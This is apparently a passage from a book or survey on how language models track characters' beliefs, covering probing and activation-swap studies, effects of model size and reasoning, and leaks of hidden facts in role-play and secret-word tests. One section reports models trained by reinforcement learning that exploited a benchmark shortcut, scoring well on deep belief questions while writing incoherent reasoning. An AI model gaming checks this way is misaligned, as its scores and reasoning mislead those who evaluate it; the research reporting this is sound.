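A linear probe is a simple formula that tests whether activations contain a particular piece of information. To build one for Anna's belief, a researcher would give the model many short stories, each followed by a statement such as "The cup is blue", and label each statement as true or false from Anna's point of view. The probe then estimates the probability that the statement is true for her:

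p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of multipliers, one for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The researcher adjusts w and b until the estimates match the labels. If the probe also works on new stories, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested whether a character's beliefs can be read from the attention heads of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. For every attention head, the researchers fitted one probe for what Noor believes and another for what is really in the jug. The probes for the jug's contents were accurate on many heads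 in all but the earliest layers. Most of the probes for Noor's belief did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Zhu and colleagues also shifted the activations of the most informative heads while the model answered questions. They shifted these activations in the direction the probes associated with "true for Noor but false in reality". Mistral's accuracy on stories where Noor missed the swap rose from 33% to 66%, while shifts in random directions changed almost nothing. On stories where she saw the swap, its accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

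The shift may work partly by pushing answers away from the truth. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy on the missed swaps rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories it got right in both versions only rose from 37% to 38%. In Mistral that share rose from 31% to 58%, which is harder to explain that way. The direction found with belief questions also raised Mistral's score for predicting what a mistaken character would do from 30% to 40%, so the representation has a small influence on predicted actions.

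Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) extended this work to several model families and sizes. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, representations of the truth were fairly stable when the wording of the prompt changed, while representations of other people's beliefs shifted even with changes that should make no difference. Representations of beliefs were more reliable in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. If the same holds for the cup, rewording the text could disturb the model's representation of Anna's belief (blue) but not of the real colour (red), so its mistakes would tend towards red. This might partly explain why a new prompt layout made some role-playing models leak information, but nobody has tested the connection.

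### Swapping activations between two texts

To find out which activations a model's answer depends on, researchers use an interchange intervention. With the cup it works like this:

1. Run the model on "Anna believes the cup is blue. Anna thinks the cup is". It answers "blue".
2. Run it on the same text with "red" in place of "blue", and save some of its activations.
3. Run the first text again, but replace the matching activations with the saved ones and leave everything else alone.
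4. Check the answer. If it is now "red", the replaced activations carried the colour.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used such swaps to trace how Llama-3-70B answers questions about beliefs. In their stories, two people each fill an opaque container. For example, Ben fills a bottle with beer, and then Anna fills a cup with coffee. The correct answer to what Anna believes the cup contains is "coffee", but for the bottle it is "unknown", unless the story says that she can see what Ben does.

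A model reads the story before the question, so it has no information yet about which belief it will need. Prakash and colleagues found that Llama labels the people, containers and drinks by order of appearance (first person, second person, first drink and so on) and copies the labels for the person and the container to the word for the drink. If Anna is the second person, the cup is the second container and coffee is the second drink, the word "coffee" carries the labels for Anna and the cup. When the question mentions Anna and the cup, the model uses their labels to find the drink with matching ones. This gives it only the label "second drink", which it then uses to fetch the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback.

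The best evidence comes from copying activations between two stories. The first is like the one about beer and coffee, with the question about Anna's cup. In the second, Anna and her cup come first and the drinks are new, so the correct answer is tea. Activations from the second story were copied into the first, at the last position before the answer. When they were copied after layer 56, Llama answered "tea" in all 80 test cases, because by then the activations contained the drink itself. When they were copied between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At that stage, the activations must have contained only the label "first drink", which refers to Anna's tea in the second story but to Ben's beer in the first.

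In another swap, Prakash and colleagues started from a story in which Anna can't see Ben's actions, so the model answers "unknown" when asked what she believes about his bottle. They then copied in activations from a version in which she can see them. Copying the activations for the sentence about visibility changed the answer when done between layers 10 and 23, and copying those for the question changed it when done after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, they had to copy both to change the answer. They concluded that in these middle layers the model connects the question to the sentence about visibility and retrieves information about what Anna saw. They are less certain exactly what that information is, though the label for Ben would fit their results.

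They found similar mechanisms in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. They only used stories that the models answered correctly, so the results show how a model tracks beliefs successfully but don't explain its failures. The prompt also told the models to answer "unknown" when a character was unaware of something, which models are rarely told in ordinary conversation.

### A slot for the colour and a selector for the question

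In these stories, Anna lacks a fact but has no false belief. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied the harder case, in which the text says that Anna believes the cup is blue when it is really red. They used Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models with 7 and 14 billion weights.

A program searched the activations for a small part that would change the answer when swapped. This part, called the value slot, holds the colour. The initial search used only questions about Anna's belief, such as "Anna thinks the cup is". If the slot held something like "blue, according to Anna", swapping it should have had little effect on answers about the cup's real colour.

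Swapping the slot affected answers about belief and answers about reality almost equally. Steele and colleagues measured how much of the slot's control over belief answers carried over to reality answers, and the other way round, after subtracting the effect of swapping a random part of the same size. For example, if a swap changed every belief answer and 90% of reality answers, and random swaps changed none, the transfer would be 90%. Transfer was 89–95% for the main Qwen and Mistral models and 85–89% for OLMo. It was 94% when they tested materials instead of colours. So the slot stores "blue" and "red" in the same way, without marking either as a belief or a fact.

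A probe that Steele and colleagues fitted to the activations at the colour words in one Qwen model still distinguished believed colours from real ones perfectly in layers 1 to 28. The information was present, but not in the part that determined the answer. The probe result alone would have suggested that the slot marks beliefs.

Part of the activations at the end of the question, which Steele and colleagues call a router, determines whether the model answers with the real colour or the one Anna believes. They copied a small part of the activations from a text about a different object and colour, such as "Ben believes the door is green", into the end of a question that doesn't mention belief, such as "The cup is". The models normally complete this with the real colour, red. After the swap, they always answered "blue", Anna's belief about the cup, and not "green". The copied part therefore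 made the models answer with the belief but did not carry the colour itself. Copying from a text about reality had the opposite effect, changing the answer from "blue" to "red" where the model would otherwise have given Anna's belief.

Belief and reality have separate selectors. Substituting one for the other produced at most 28% of the effect in any model. Steele and colleagues then removed the selectors without copying anything in. Removing the belief selector cut OLMo's accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to zero, and its answers moved towards the real colour. Without this selector, the model answers as if Anna also knew that the cup is red.

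### When the text doesn't state the belief

People rarely state their beliefs, so a model usually has to infer them. Steele and colleagues tested this with stories in which Ben paints the cup blue, Carol paints it red, and Anna sees only one of them do it. When they changed which painter Anna saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about her belief in 99% of 200 cases, Qwen2.5-14B in 98.5%, and Mistral-7B in 99.5%. When the text stated what Anna believed, adding a sentence about what she saw almost never changed the answer.

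They think that a lookback fills the slot when the model has to infer the belief, and that a stated belief goes into the slot directly. In the models without instruction training, the slice of activations that controlled stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and vice versa, with 74–97% transfer. The evidence for the lookback is weaker, because changing who saw what alters only the text. It shows that the answer depends on what Anna could see, but not which part of the model works this out.

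The models in these tests also only completed template sentences with one of a few colours, and those without instruction training needed worked examples to give the real colour reliably. The two 7-billion-weight Qwen models answered both kinds of question accurately enough in only one of five samples of test items, although the transfer figures were similar in all five. The 14-billion-weight model passed in every sample.

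### Beliefs, paintings and facts from training

The selector may not be specific to minds. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), used sentences such as "In the painting, the cup is blue" and "Yesterday the cup was blue". A part of the activations trained to control one kind of context also controlled the others, with a transfer score of 0.71 to 0.89 depending on the model. The models apparently store Anna's belief that the cup is blue as another version of the cup, much as they store the colour it has in a picture.

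This might help explain why some models can report that Mary is unaware of the mouldy crisps but can't predict that she will buy them. A painted cup's colour doesn't affect what anybody does next, so a mechanism that treats a belief like the colour of a cup could report the belief without connecting it to behaviour. This explanation is speculative. The companion paper also used three models of about 3 billion weights that, in the other study, had failed to track reliably what an observer saw.

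The real colour of Anna's cup is given in the context, but a model also stores facts in its weights. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines statements such as "James believes the World Cup final is in Los Angeles", when the model has learned in training that the final is in New Jersey. In Pythia-1B, a very small model, disabling one attention head cut accuracy on James's belief from 86% to 34%. Disabling three other heads cut accuracy on the real location from 78% to 21%, but raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%. The model's own knowledge and the belief it attributes to James seem to compete, so weakening one favours the other.

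I would treat this result cautiously. Mechanist is an AI system that designs and runs its own experiments, so it could make errors at several stages, although it found similar heads in another model family. Also, James's answer appears in the prompt while the true one doesn't, so a head that only copies words from the prompt would look like one that represents beliefs.

### What this suggests about leaks

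The experiments with the cup suggest that a hidden fact is always available to the model and that nothing in the slot stops the model from using it. The model has to avoid using the fact when it writes. In the van sale, the £6,000 from the owner's note would be stored in the same way as the £7,500 from the advertisement, and the model would have to select what Priya knows every time it writes something that depends on the price.

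The wording of a question can make it easier for a model to answer from someone else's point of view. "What does Priya think he would accept?" contains the kind of phrase that triggered the belief selector in the experiments. If she only asks whether Friday suits for a viewing, her message contains no cue to answer from her point of view. This would fit the results in which role-playing models correctly said a character hadn't heard a remark, then repeated it in character. *Agentic Large Language Models* similarly suggests that models may use what they know about beliefs only when the text looks like a test of theory of mind.

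But nobody has shown that a failure of these mechanisms causes leaks in free conversation. In all the experiments with swapped activations, the model gave short answers to direct questions or completed unfinished sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, nobody appears to have altered a model's representations of beliefs while it was interacting with others. Leaks may also have other causes. When a secret word influences the setting of a story, the model isn't choosing between two values for the same thing, so this kind of selector may not be involved.

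Gemma-4-31B would be a good model for testing whether failed selection causes leaks, because it leaked what its character hadn't heard in one prompt layout and almost never in another. Researchers could look for a selector in the second layout, copy it into the first, and count the leaks. A sharp drop would be the first direct evidence that failed selection causes them.

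## Do larger models make fewer of these mistakes?

If the garage's model keeps giving away the £6,000, the owner might try a larger one. Developers measure a model's size by its number of weights, so a 7B model has 7 billion. Comparisons of larger and smaller models often mix size with other differences, because a newer model has usually had different training as well as more weights. Developers of proprietary models rarely publish the number of weights, so we can't tell how much of the difference between GPT-6 Sol and a small open-weight model comes from size. The clearest evidence comes from families of open-weight models, in which one developer trains several sizes in a similar way.

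### False-belief stories

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models from five families on short stories like the one in the Sally-Anne test. In one, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. David is away during the move in half of the versions and sees it in the other half. The model then completes a sentence such as "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to "garage" and "fridge".

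Across the 41 models, accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in weights, while the amount of training text and instruction training made no significant difference. Average accuracy was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%, and only 14 models reliably shifted their probabilities according to whether the character had seen the move. The 13B versions of OLMo 2 had the best score, 74.5%, ahead of the 32B versions but below the 82.7% that people scored. Trott and colleagues also tested seven other models, five of them with 70 billion weights or slightly more. All seven were sensitive to what the character had seen, but they scored between 57.8% and 73.4%, below the best 13B score.

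Steele and colleagues found a sharper change with size, using the stories in which two people paint the cup and Anna sees only one of them do it. Three models with about 3 billion weights failed and three with 7 billion succeeded. Among the small models, Pythia tended to name whichever colour came last, so its accuracy halved when the painter Anna had seen went first. Falcon3 was unreliable. Qwen2.5 got 87% right, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on the order of the painters.

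Qwen is the only family tested at both sizes, so some of the difference may come from model family rather than size. The threshold also depends on the prompt. After four worked examples, the 3B Qwen model did equally well in either order, so it could already work out what Anna believed. When the text stated both Anna's belief and a conflicting fact, worked examples raised the 7B model to 95%, but the 3B model learned to rely on sentence order and its answers about Anna's belief got worse. The smallest models may therefore be able to work out what someone believes but not to keep that belief apart from a fact that contradicts it.

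### Larger models and the word "thinks"

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 open-weight models on the same 192 passages. Larger models did better when David missed the move and worse when he saw it. They looked separately at the stories in which he sees the move because a model that always answered "garage" would pass every story in which he misses it.

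The table gives the percentage of passages that OLMo 2 models completed correctly at the end of pre-training, when a model has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Each passage ends either with "David thinks the wine is in the" or with words like "David goes to get the wine from the".

| Story and ending | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David missed the move, "goes to get" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
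| David missed the move, "thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| David saw the move, "goes to get" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| David saw the move, "thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |
| Average | 52 | 57 | 64 | 73 |

With the "goes to get" ending, the 7B model nearly always sent David to the fridge, whether or not he knew the wine was there. The curse of knowledge would produce this pattern. The 13B model made the opposite mistake. When David had watched Marta move the wine and the passage ended with "thinks", it usually still chose the garage. A model with this bias might assume that Priya is unaware of a price cut she has just read about.

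Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace the bias to the word "thinks". People tend to write "David thinks" when David is wrong or when they aren't sure he is right, and larger models seem to learn this association more strongly. To test this explanation, the researchers measured how the activations of an instruction-tuned 7B OLMo model differed between "thinks" and "goes to get" passages. They then added that difference to the model's activations while it read other "goes to get" passages. The model got better at the stories in which David missed the move and worse at those in which he saw it. Trott and colleagues found that people have the same bias, to about the same degree as a typical model. But whether the character had seen the move affected people's answers much more than any model's.

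The larger OLMo models still scored higher on average, but the two studies differ on which model is best. The 13B model averages 64% in the table but reached 74.5% in the study by Trott and colleagues. The two teams may have tested versions from different stages of training, and they used different methods to calculate a word's probability when a model splits the word into pieces.

### Larger models that leak more

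In these stories, the model only has to say what somebody believes. But larger models often do worse than smaller ones when they have to keep a fact out of their own writing. The role-play figures below are net use of speech in a language the character doesn't know. The story figures are scores on the matching test, where guessing would give 50%.

| Test | Family | Smaller models | Larger models |
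|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Qwen3.5 | 13.9 pp at 0.8B | 82.7 pp at 9B |
| Role-play | Gemma-4 | 12.8 pp at E2B, a very small version | 69.7 pp at 12B, 45.7 pp at 31B |
| Secret-word stories | Llama 3 | No detectable leak at 3B or 8B | 84% at 70B |
| Secret-word stories | Gemma 3 | 59% at 4B | 83–84% at 12B and 27B |

The largest Gemma-4 model leaked less than the 12B one, but its leak was still 45.7 pp in scenes where the record only listed the languages the character speaks. It avoided leaks reliably only when Zhang also stated in the record that the character had not understood the remark, which reduced the leak to 3.1 pp.

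Holtzman and West describe a sharp rise in leakage between 8 and 12 billion weights, but that range combines results from two model families. Llama's leakage appeared somewhere between 8 and 70 billion weights, and Gemma's grew most between 4 and 12 billion, so the two may not share a threshold. The three Llama models also come from different releases (3.2, 3.1 and 3.3), which may have been trained differently.

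They suggest that larger models leak more because these models pay better attention to the developer's instructions, where the secret is, and write more varied stories, which leaves more choices for the secret to influence.

Some cruder leaks become rarer in stronger models. In the SocialGym games, for example, the two strongest models never gave the secret word itself as their clue.

### Holding back, or not noticing?

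A small model may leak little because it failed to pick up the secret from the text. A researcher could test this by checking how often the model uses the same fact when it is allowed to. Suppose a small model playing a character repeats a remark in 15% of replies when the character heard it, and in 14% when she didn't. Its leak rate is low, but whether she heard the remark makes almost no difference to how often the model repeats it. Zhang ran this kind of check on the main models and also tested whether they could translate the hidden speech, but gives no such figures for the smallest ones.

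The same doubt applies to the stories. Holtzman and West tested only five much larger models without an instruction to keep the secret, so we don't know whether Llama 3B would write about violins even without that instruction. The reader was also usually a copy of the writer, and a small model may be too weak a reader to notice a clue. The two outside readers, Opus and DeepSeek, read none of the small models' stories.

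Perhaps models become able to detect a secret at one size and to withhold it only at a larger one. Gemma-4 fits this, since its leak rises and then falls as model size increases. Qwen seems to fit too, with a leak of over 80 pp at 9B and about 50 pp at 27B. But the 27B model belongs to a later release, Qwen3.8, so better training may explain the difference. The drop in Gemma's leak is also fragile, since changing the layout of the scene record brought the leak back.

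DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the best available test of this idea, because it is much larger than the other open-weight models in the role-play study. It correctly stated what the character could perceive in every scene and translated the hidden speech 96% of the time. Its leak of speech the character couldn't understand was still 71.2 pp. The leak fell to 43.4 pp when the record showed that the character had not understood, and to 21.2 pp when a plain sentence stated that the character didn't speak the language. So DeepSeek leaks less when told that its character doesn't understand, but its size has not made it withhold the speech unprompted.

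This suggests that training is why most of the proprietary models rarely leaked, though a single model is weak evidence. The proprietary models may also have had an advantage in the test, because three of the six can't run without some reasoning, whereas the open-weight models ran with reasoning switched off. Whatever the proprietary models' developers did, it doesn't prevent every kind of leak. In the secret-word stories, Claude Opus 4.6 leaked about as much as the open-weight Llama 4 and DeepSeek V3.2.

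Training can change results while size stays the same. Steele and colleagues told models that Ben thinks a cup is blue and Anna knows it is red, and asked what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Before instruction training, Qwen2.5-7B gave the right colour in 9% of cases, and larger versions without that training, up to 32B, also failed. After instruction training, the 7B model got 94% right. Even without instruction training, it could answer almost perfectly when the prompt walked it through the two steps, which suggests that the training taught it to use an ability it already had.

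Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a modest overall gain from instruction training across the 17 models, while Trott and colleagues found no significant effect across their 41. Neither study tested whether models can keep a secret. Running the role-play scenes on the same model before and after instruction training would test more directly whether the training helps with that.

### Newer against older models

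The best score on FANToM rose sharply between 2023 and 2026, but the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. SimpleToM allows a cleaner comparison because several OpenAI models answered the same questions. GPT-5 scored about 15 percentage points higher than GPT-4o at predicting what people would do. But it scored about 20 points lower than o1-preview, a reasoning model released almost a year earlier, so newer models don't always do better.

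*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compares GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released about two years later, on matching anonymous answers to writers of different ages. Accuracy rose from 25% to 63%, while average confidence fell from 86% to 64%, so the newer model's confidence nearly matched its accuracy. In 15 sessions GPT-5.6 Sol declined to guess, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably infer age from a writing sample. DeepSeek V4, another recent model, had the lowest accuracy in the blind version of the test and never declined. The researchers conclude that progress depends on whether a developer trains for it and doesn't follow automatically from size or release date.

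Guessing an author's age is a different skill from tracking what someone knows, so this result is weak evidence about whether a newer model would handle Priya's case better. But it shows how far two recent models can differ on the same test.

### What a trend would need

To show that newer models make fewer of these mistakes, researchers would have to give successive models the same task in the same prompt format and grade the answers the same way. No published series of tests from 2026 seems to do this for the ability to track who knows what.

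*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on the same recorded conversations, in which a helper tells a worker which piece to place on a board. Each model received individual instructions from these conversations, with the same prompt and preceding dialogue, so differences between the models can't come from one having had an easier conversation. But a model's reply doesn't affect what happens next, so a model that asks a good question never gets to use the answer. The comparison is also noisy. When GPT-4.1 was given the recorded turns in this format, it chose the same piece as it had in the original conversation in only 86% of cases, so a small change between releases would mean little.

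A series based on the role-play scenes would need several prompt formats, because a model can keep a secret in one and reveal it in another. It would also have to report how often each model uses facts that its character does know. Otherwise, a model that says very little would seem good at keeping secrets. For the secret-word stories, one strong outside reader should judge every model. Zhang has released the role-play scenes, so others can run them on each new model. But developers could also train on them, so a fair series would need some unpublished scenes.

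## Does reasoning before answering help?

Researchers have tested whether reasoning before answering helps a model track what other people know, and have reached opposite conclusions. It ought to help, because a model that writes "Priya hasn't read the note" before it replies gives itself the kind of reminder that raised models' scores in SimpleToM. The open-weight models in Zhang's role-play scenes ran with reasoning switched off, so they couldn't work out what their characters knew before speaking. Developers of reasoning models often let users choose how much a model thinks, a setting called reasoning effort. Users can also ask an ordinary model to reason step by step in its answer.

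### Steadier answers to altered stories

De Haan and colleagues think reasoning before answering helps. Of the models they tested on altered false-belief stories, only Claude could run with thinking switched off, so they tested it both ways. On 14 one-point questions, Claude scored 10 with thinking and 7 without. Both versions scored zero on the four questions about transparent containers and an object sitting on top of its container, so the gap comes from the other ten.

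In one of the altered stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Without reasoning first, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, because the label would override his memory of filling it. When asked why, it changed its answer to toys, and de Haan and colleagues gave it half marks. On easier stories about lies, jokes and bluffs, Claude scored the same with and without reasoning.

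De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes a model better at finding answers it could already reach, but doesn't give it a new way of thinking about minds. Suppose a model answers the question about Jake correctly in three attempts out of ten before reasoning training and in nine out of ten afterwards. The training made it more reliable at a question it could already answer correctly. If it had failed all of a hundred attempts beforehand, the training would have added something new. De Haan and colleagues recommend a test like this but didn't run one. Claude with its thinking off is not the same as Claude before reasoning training. A gap of three points on 14 questions could also shrink or grow with more stories.

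### Five comparisons that point both ways

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, found no consistent gain when they compared five reasoning models with four that answer directly. All nine date from 2024 and 2025. They used three benchmarks:

- HiToM tells stories in which people move an object and leave the room one by one, then asks questions with up to four layers of belief, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the object is.
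- ToMATO contains conversations between two models playing characters, with questions about what one of them believes, wants, intends, feels or knows.
- ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states, including emotions and desires as well as beliefs.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the model that answers directly and then for the one that reasons. Each of the two Qwen rows compares one model with its reasoning off and on.

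| Pair | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

The reasoning model did better in every pair on ToMBench and worse in every pair on ToMATO, with mixed results on HiToM. Gaps of a few points mean little here, because in a separate test Gong and colleagues recorded 52.5% on HiToM for Qwen3-32B without reasoning, six points below the figure in the table.

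The HiToM average also hides the reasoning models' advantage on one-layer questions, such as what Priya believes in the van sale. On these questions, the reasoning model did better in all five pairs. For example, o3 scored 91.2% and GPT-4o 69.2%. The reasoning models' losses came from deeper questions. With four layers, DeepSeek-R1 got 19.6% right and DeepSeek-V3 60.8%.

Qwen3-32B's results on the four-layer questions give some support to the idea that reasoning affects which answers a model finds. It solved 58 questions both with and without reasoning, 49 only with reasoning, and 39 only without it. The same weights could therefore solve at least 146 of these questions, though neither mode solved more than 107. Some of the difference in which questions each mode solved may be luck, since any two attempts at hard questions will differ.

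### Does more effort make things worse?

Gong and colleagues also ran o3 at different levels of reasoning effort. On HiToM, it scored 83.8% at the lowest level and 69.3% at the highest. Both scores are above GPT-4o's 60.7%, so the result suggests that a little reasoning works better than a lot, but not that no reasoning would be best. On the other two benchmarks, effort made almost no difference.

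Gong and colleagues argue that long reasoning about beliefs tends to drift away from a sound first answer, because a model can't check its steps as it can in mathematics. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes on HiToM are concentrated in its longest replies, of around 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% when they stopped its thinking after 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and made it answer, compared with 48.1% when they let it think freely.

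A limit on reply length may be a simpler explanation for these results. Where the settings allowed, Gong and colleagues limited each reply to 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English, which is close to where R1's mistakes cluster. A model that reaches the limit while still thinking gives no answer. If such replies counted as wrong, making a model stop early and answer would raise its score even if long thinking did no harm. If the limit also covered o3's hidden reasoning, o3 would have reached it more often at high effort. Harder questions also take longer to think about, so long replies would contain more mistakes even without a limit.

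The answer options also affected scores. HiToM's example questions list 15 possible places. When Gong and colleagues removed the lists, R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and that of Qwen3-8B with reasoning rose from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. The models' written reasoning suggests that, given a list, they look for reasons to pick one option or another instead of following the events. Nobody gives the garage's model a list of things Priya might believe, so the scores without options are probably a better guide to ordinary use.

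In other tests, more reasoning effort raised some scores and lowered others. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a 2025 study of older OpenAI models. On FANToM, o1 answered every question correctly in 28.3% of scenarios at low effort and 37.9% at high effort. On a reworded set of stories like the Sally-Anne test, o3-mini's score rose from 62.5% at low effort to 99.5% at high effort when a character held a false belief, but fell from 65.5% to 28.5% when the belief was true. Its average stayed at 64%.

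More thinking had apparently made o3-mini overcorrect for the curse of knowledge, by assuming too readily that people don't know things.

### Thinking and leaks

These benchmarks use direct questions about what people know and feel. Zhang turned on reasoning for seven open-weight models in the role-play scenes to test whether it also helps a model avoid using a fact its character shouldn't know. The average leak barely changed (+0.8 pp) for speech the character couldn't understand. It fell by 8.5 pp for speech the character couldn't hear, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B's leak dropped from 73 to 18 pp. With reasoning on, that model also used the fact more often when the character was allowed to know it (100% of replies, up from 61%), so its leak didn't drop because it said less.

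GLM-4.7-Flash did worse with reasoning. Its leak of speech the character couldn't understand rose from 63 to 89 pp. This model had also misread the list of the character's languages, so its reasoning may have built on that mistake. But misreading can't be the whole explanation, because in some replies its reasoning described two people gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand", and the character then told his companion where the wallet was.

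The averages are a little uncertain because long reasoning sometimes left no room for a reply. Qwen3.5-9B ran out of room before answering on 97% of prompts, so Zhang excluded it. Three other models had 8–10% of their replies cut off, which could move the averages by up to 4 percentage points.

The clearest benefit was in Claude Sonnet 5.5, a proprietary model. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high cut its leak from 26.0 to 3.0 percentage points in scenes where the record only listed the languages the character speaks. It still used the fact in every reply when the character spoke the language.

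In SNEAK, a model has to give an ally a hint about a secret word without revealing the word to an outsider. Avsian and Heck asked three models to reason step by step before writing the hint. The table shows the models' results without and with this prompt.

| Model | Utility | Leakage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5 → 84.1 | 49.9 → 67.8 | 21.0 → 21.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92.2 → 83.4 | 59.2 → 47.9 | 34.9 → 39.2 |
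| Qwen3-235B | 90.8 → 92.0 | 67.8 → 67.2 | 25.6 → 26.9 |

Reasoning made GPT-5.4's hints clearer to both listeners, so its overall score hardly changed. We would expect this if the model thought harder about its instructions, which asked for a strong hint. But Gemma became more guarded with the same instructions, so they can't fully explain the results. Having the models write several hints, check them and pick one produced no large gain either, with GPT-5.4 scoring 23.2 and Gemma 34.3.

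### Training on answers that a program can check

The reasoning models in these studies mostly learned to reason on tasks such as mathematics and code. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to reason about minds, using reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. The model writes out its thinking and then an answer, and earns one point for using the right format and one for answering correctly.

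Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question, all in the right format, and two are correct. The correct attempts earn 2 points each and the others earn 1, so the average is 1.25. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely, because they beat the average by 0.75, and the others a little less likely, because they fall 0.25 below it. Nobody grades the thinking, so the model can earn full marks with any method that gives the right answers.

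When Zhong and colleagues first tried this on HiToM, the model got more than 95% of the questions with three or four layers right, but only 89.5% of those with one or two. Its written reasoning on the deeper questions was incoherent. They found that 99% of the questions with three or four layers can be answered correctly by naming the place where the object was when the outermost person left the room. In "Where does Anna think Ben thinks Carol thinks the cup is?", that person is Anna, so the shortcut ignores what Ben and Carol think.

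Zhong and colleagues then looked for shortcuts in eight datasets. They asked a language model to propose rules from a few examples, and tested each rule on other questions. A rule counted as a shortcut if its accuracy was at least 20 percentage points higher than both guessing and always giving the most common answer. They also checked whether features such as an option's length gave away the answer. HiToM, FANToM, ToMi and ExploreToM had shortcuts. Shortcuts were more common in questions about where somebody thinks an object is than in questions about intentions.

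Zhong and colleagues don't consider this a serious flaw in benchmarks built for testing, but it complicates the results from HiToM. A model that has learned the shortcut can answer a deep question directly, while one that works through every layer could make a mistake at any of them. This may partly explain why o3 did worse with more effort. It would also fit DeepSeek-V3's scores, which fall only from 65.0% at one layer to 60.8% at four, but neither study checked whether V3 uses the shortcut. The audit is also a reason for caution about the rise in FANToM scores since 2023, because newer models may be better at finding shortcuts.

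Training on shortcuts can make a model worse on other benchmarks. After training on ExploreToM, Qwen2.5-7B's score on that benchmark rose from 62.0% to about 95%, but its score on HiToM fell from 43.6% to about 35%.

Zhong and colleagues therefore turned to the four datasets that passed. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B before and after training on OpenToM, which consists of narrative stories. The "altered" column covers stories that the researchers rewrote slightly to reverse the correct answer, for example by changing "like" to "dislike". The last column shows the models' results on ToMATO without further training.

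| Training | OpenToM | Two-layer questions only | Altered stories | ToMATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 45.7 | 46.0 | 67.5 |
| Supervised (the model learns to give the correct answer directly) | 83.1 | 77.3 | 66.0 | 56.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with thinking | 89.1 | 87.7 | 81.2 | 70.4 |

Supervised training and reinforcement learning both reached 95% on questions with one layer, so the advantage of thinking there comes mainly from harder questions. The results on altered stories are more relevant to the Ullman variations. On those stories, the model trained to think lost about half as much accuracy as the other model. Reinforcement learning without thinking reached only 78.7% on OpenToM, which suggests that written reasoning matters as well as rewards.

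To check whether the reasoning contained anything useful, Zhong and colleagues removed the final answer and gave the rest to the untrained model. That model's score on OpenToM rose from 46.4% to 74.7%, although some of the remaining text may have implied the answer.

These results contradict those of Lu and colleagues, who found in 2025 that supervised training did better than reinforcement learning. Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to the datasets, because Lu and colleagues used HiToM and ExploreToM. The gain was smaller in conversations. When Zhong and colleagues trained and tested models on ToMATO, reinforcement learning with thinking scored 90.0% and supervised training scored 87.9%. The models were also small, and the study tested how well they answered questions, not whether they became better at keeping secrets.

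### Rules that connect beliefs to actions

In SimpleToM, models often knew that a person was unaware of something but didn't use this to predict what the person would do. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) trained models to make that connection explicit by writing a short if-then rule before answering. For the barista whose coworker swaps the oat milk while she is busy, the rule might be that if Noor thinks there is oat milk in the jug, she will make the latte from that jug.

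Oh and colleagues tested Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on four benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with rules averaged 74.2%, compared with 67.0% for reinforcement learning with free-form reasoning, and the rules were about half as long. Supervised training to copy rules written by GPT-5-mini did worse than training on the answers alone (61.4% against 66.7%), so learning to produce rules didn't help unless the model was also rewarded for using them well.

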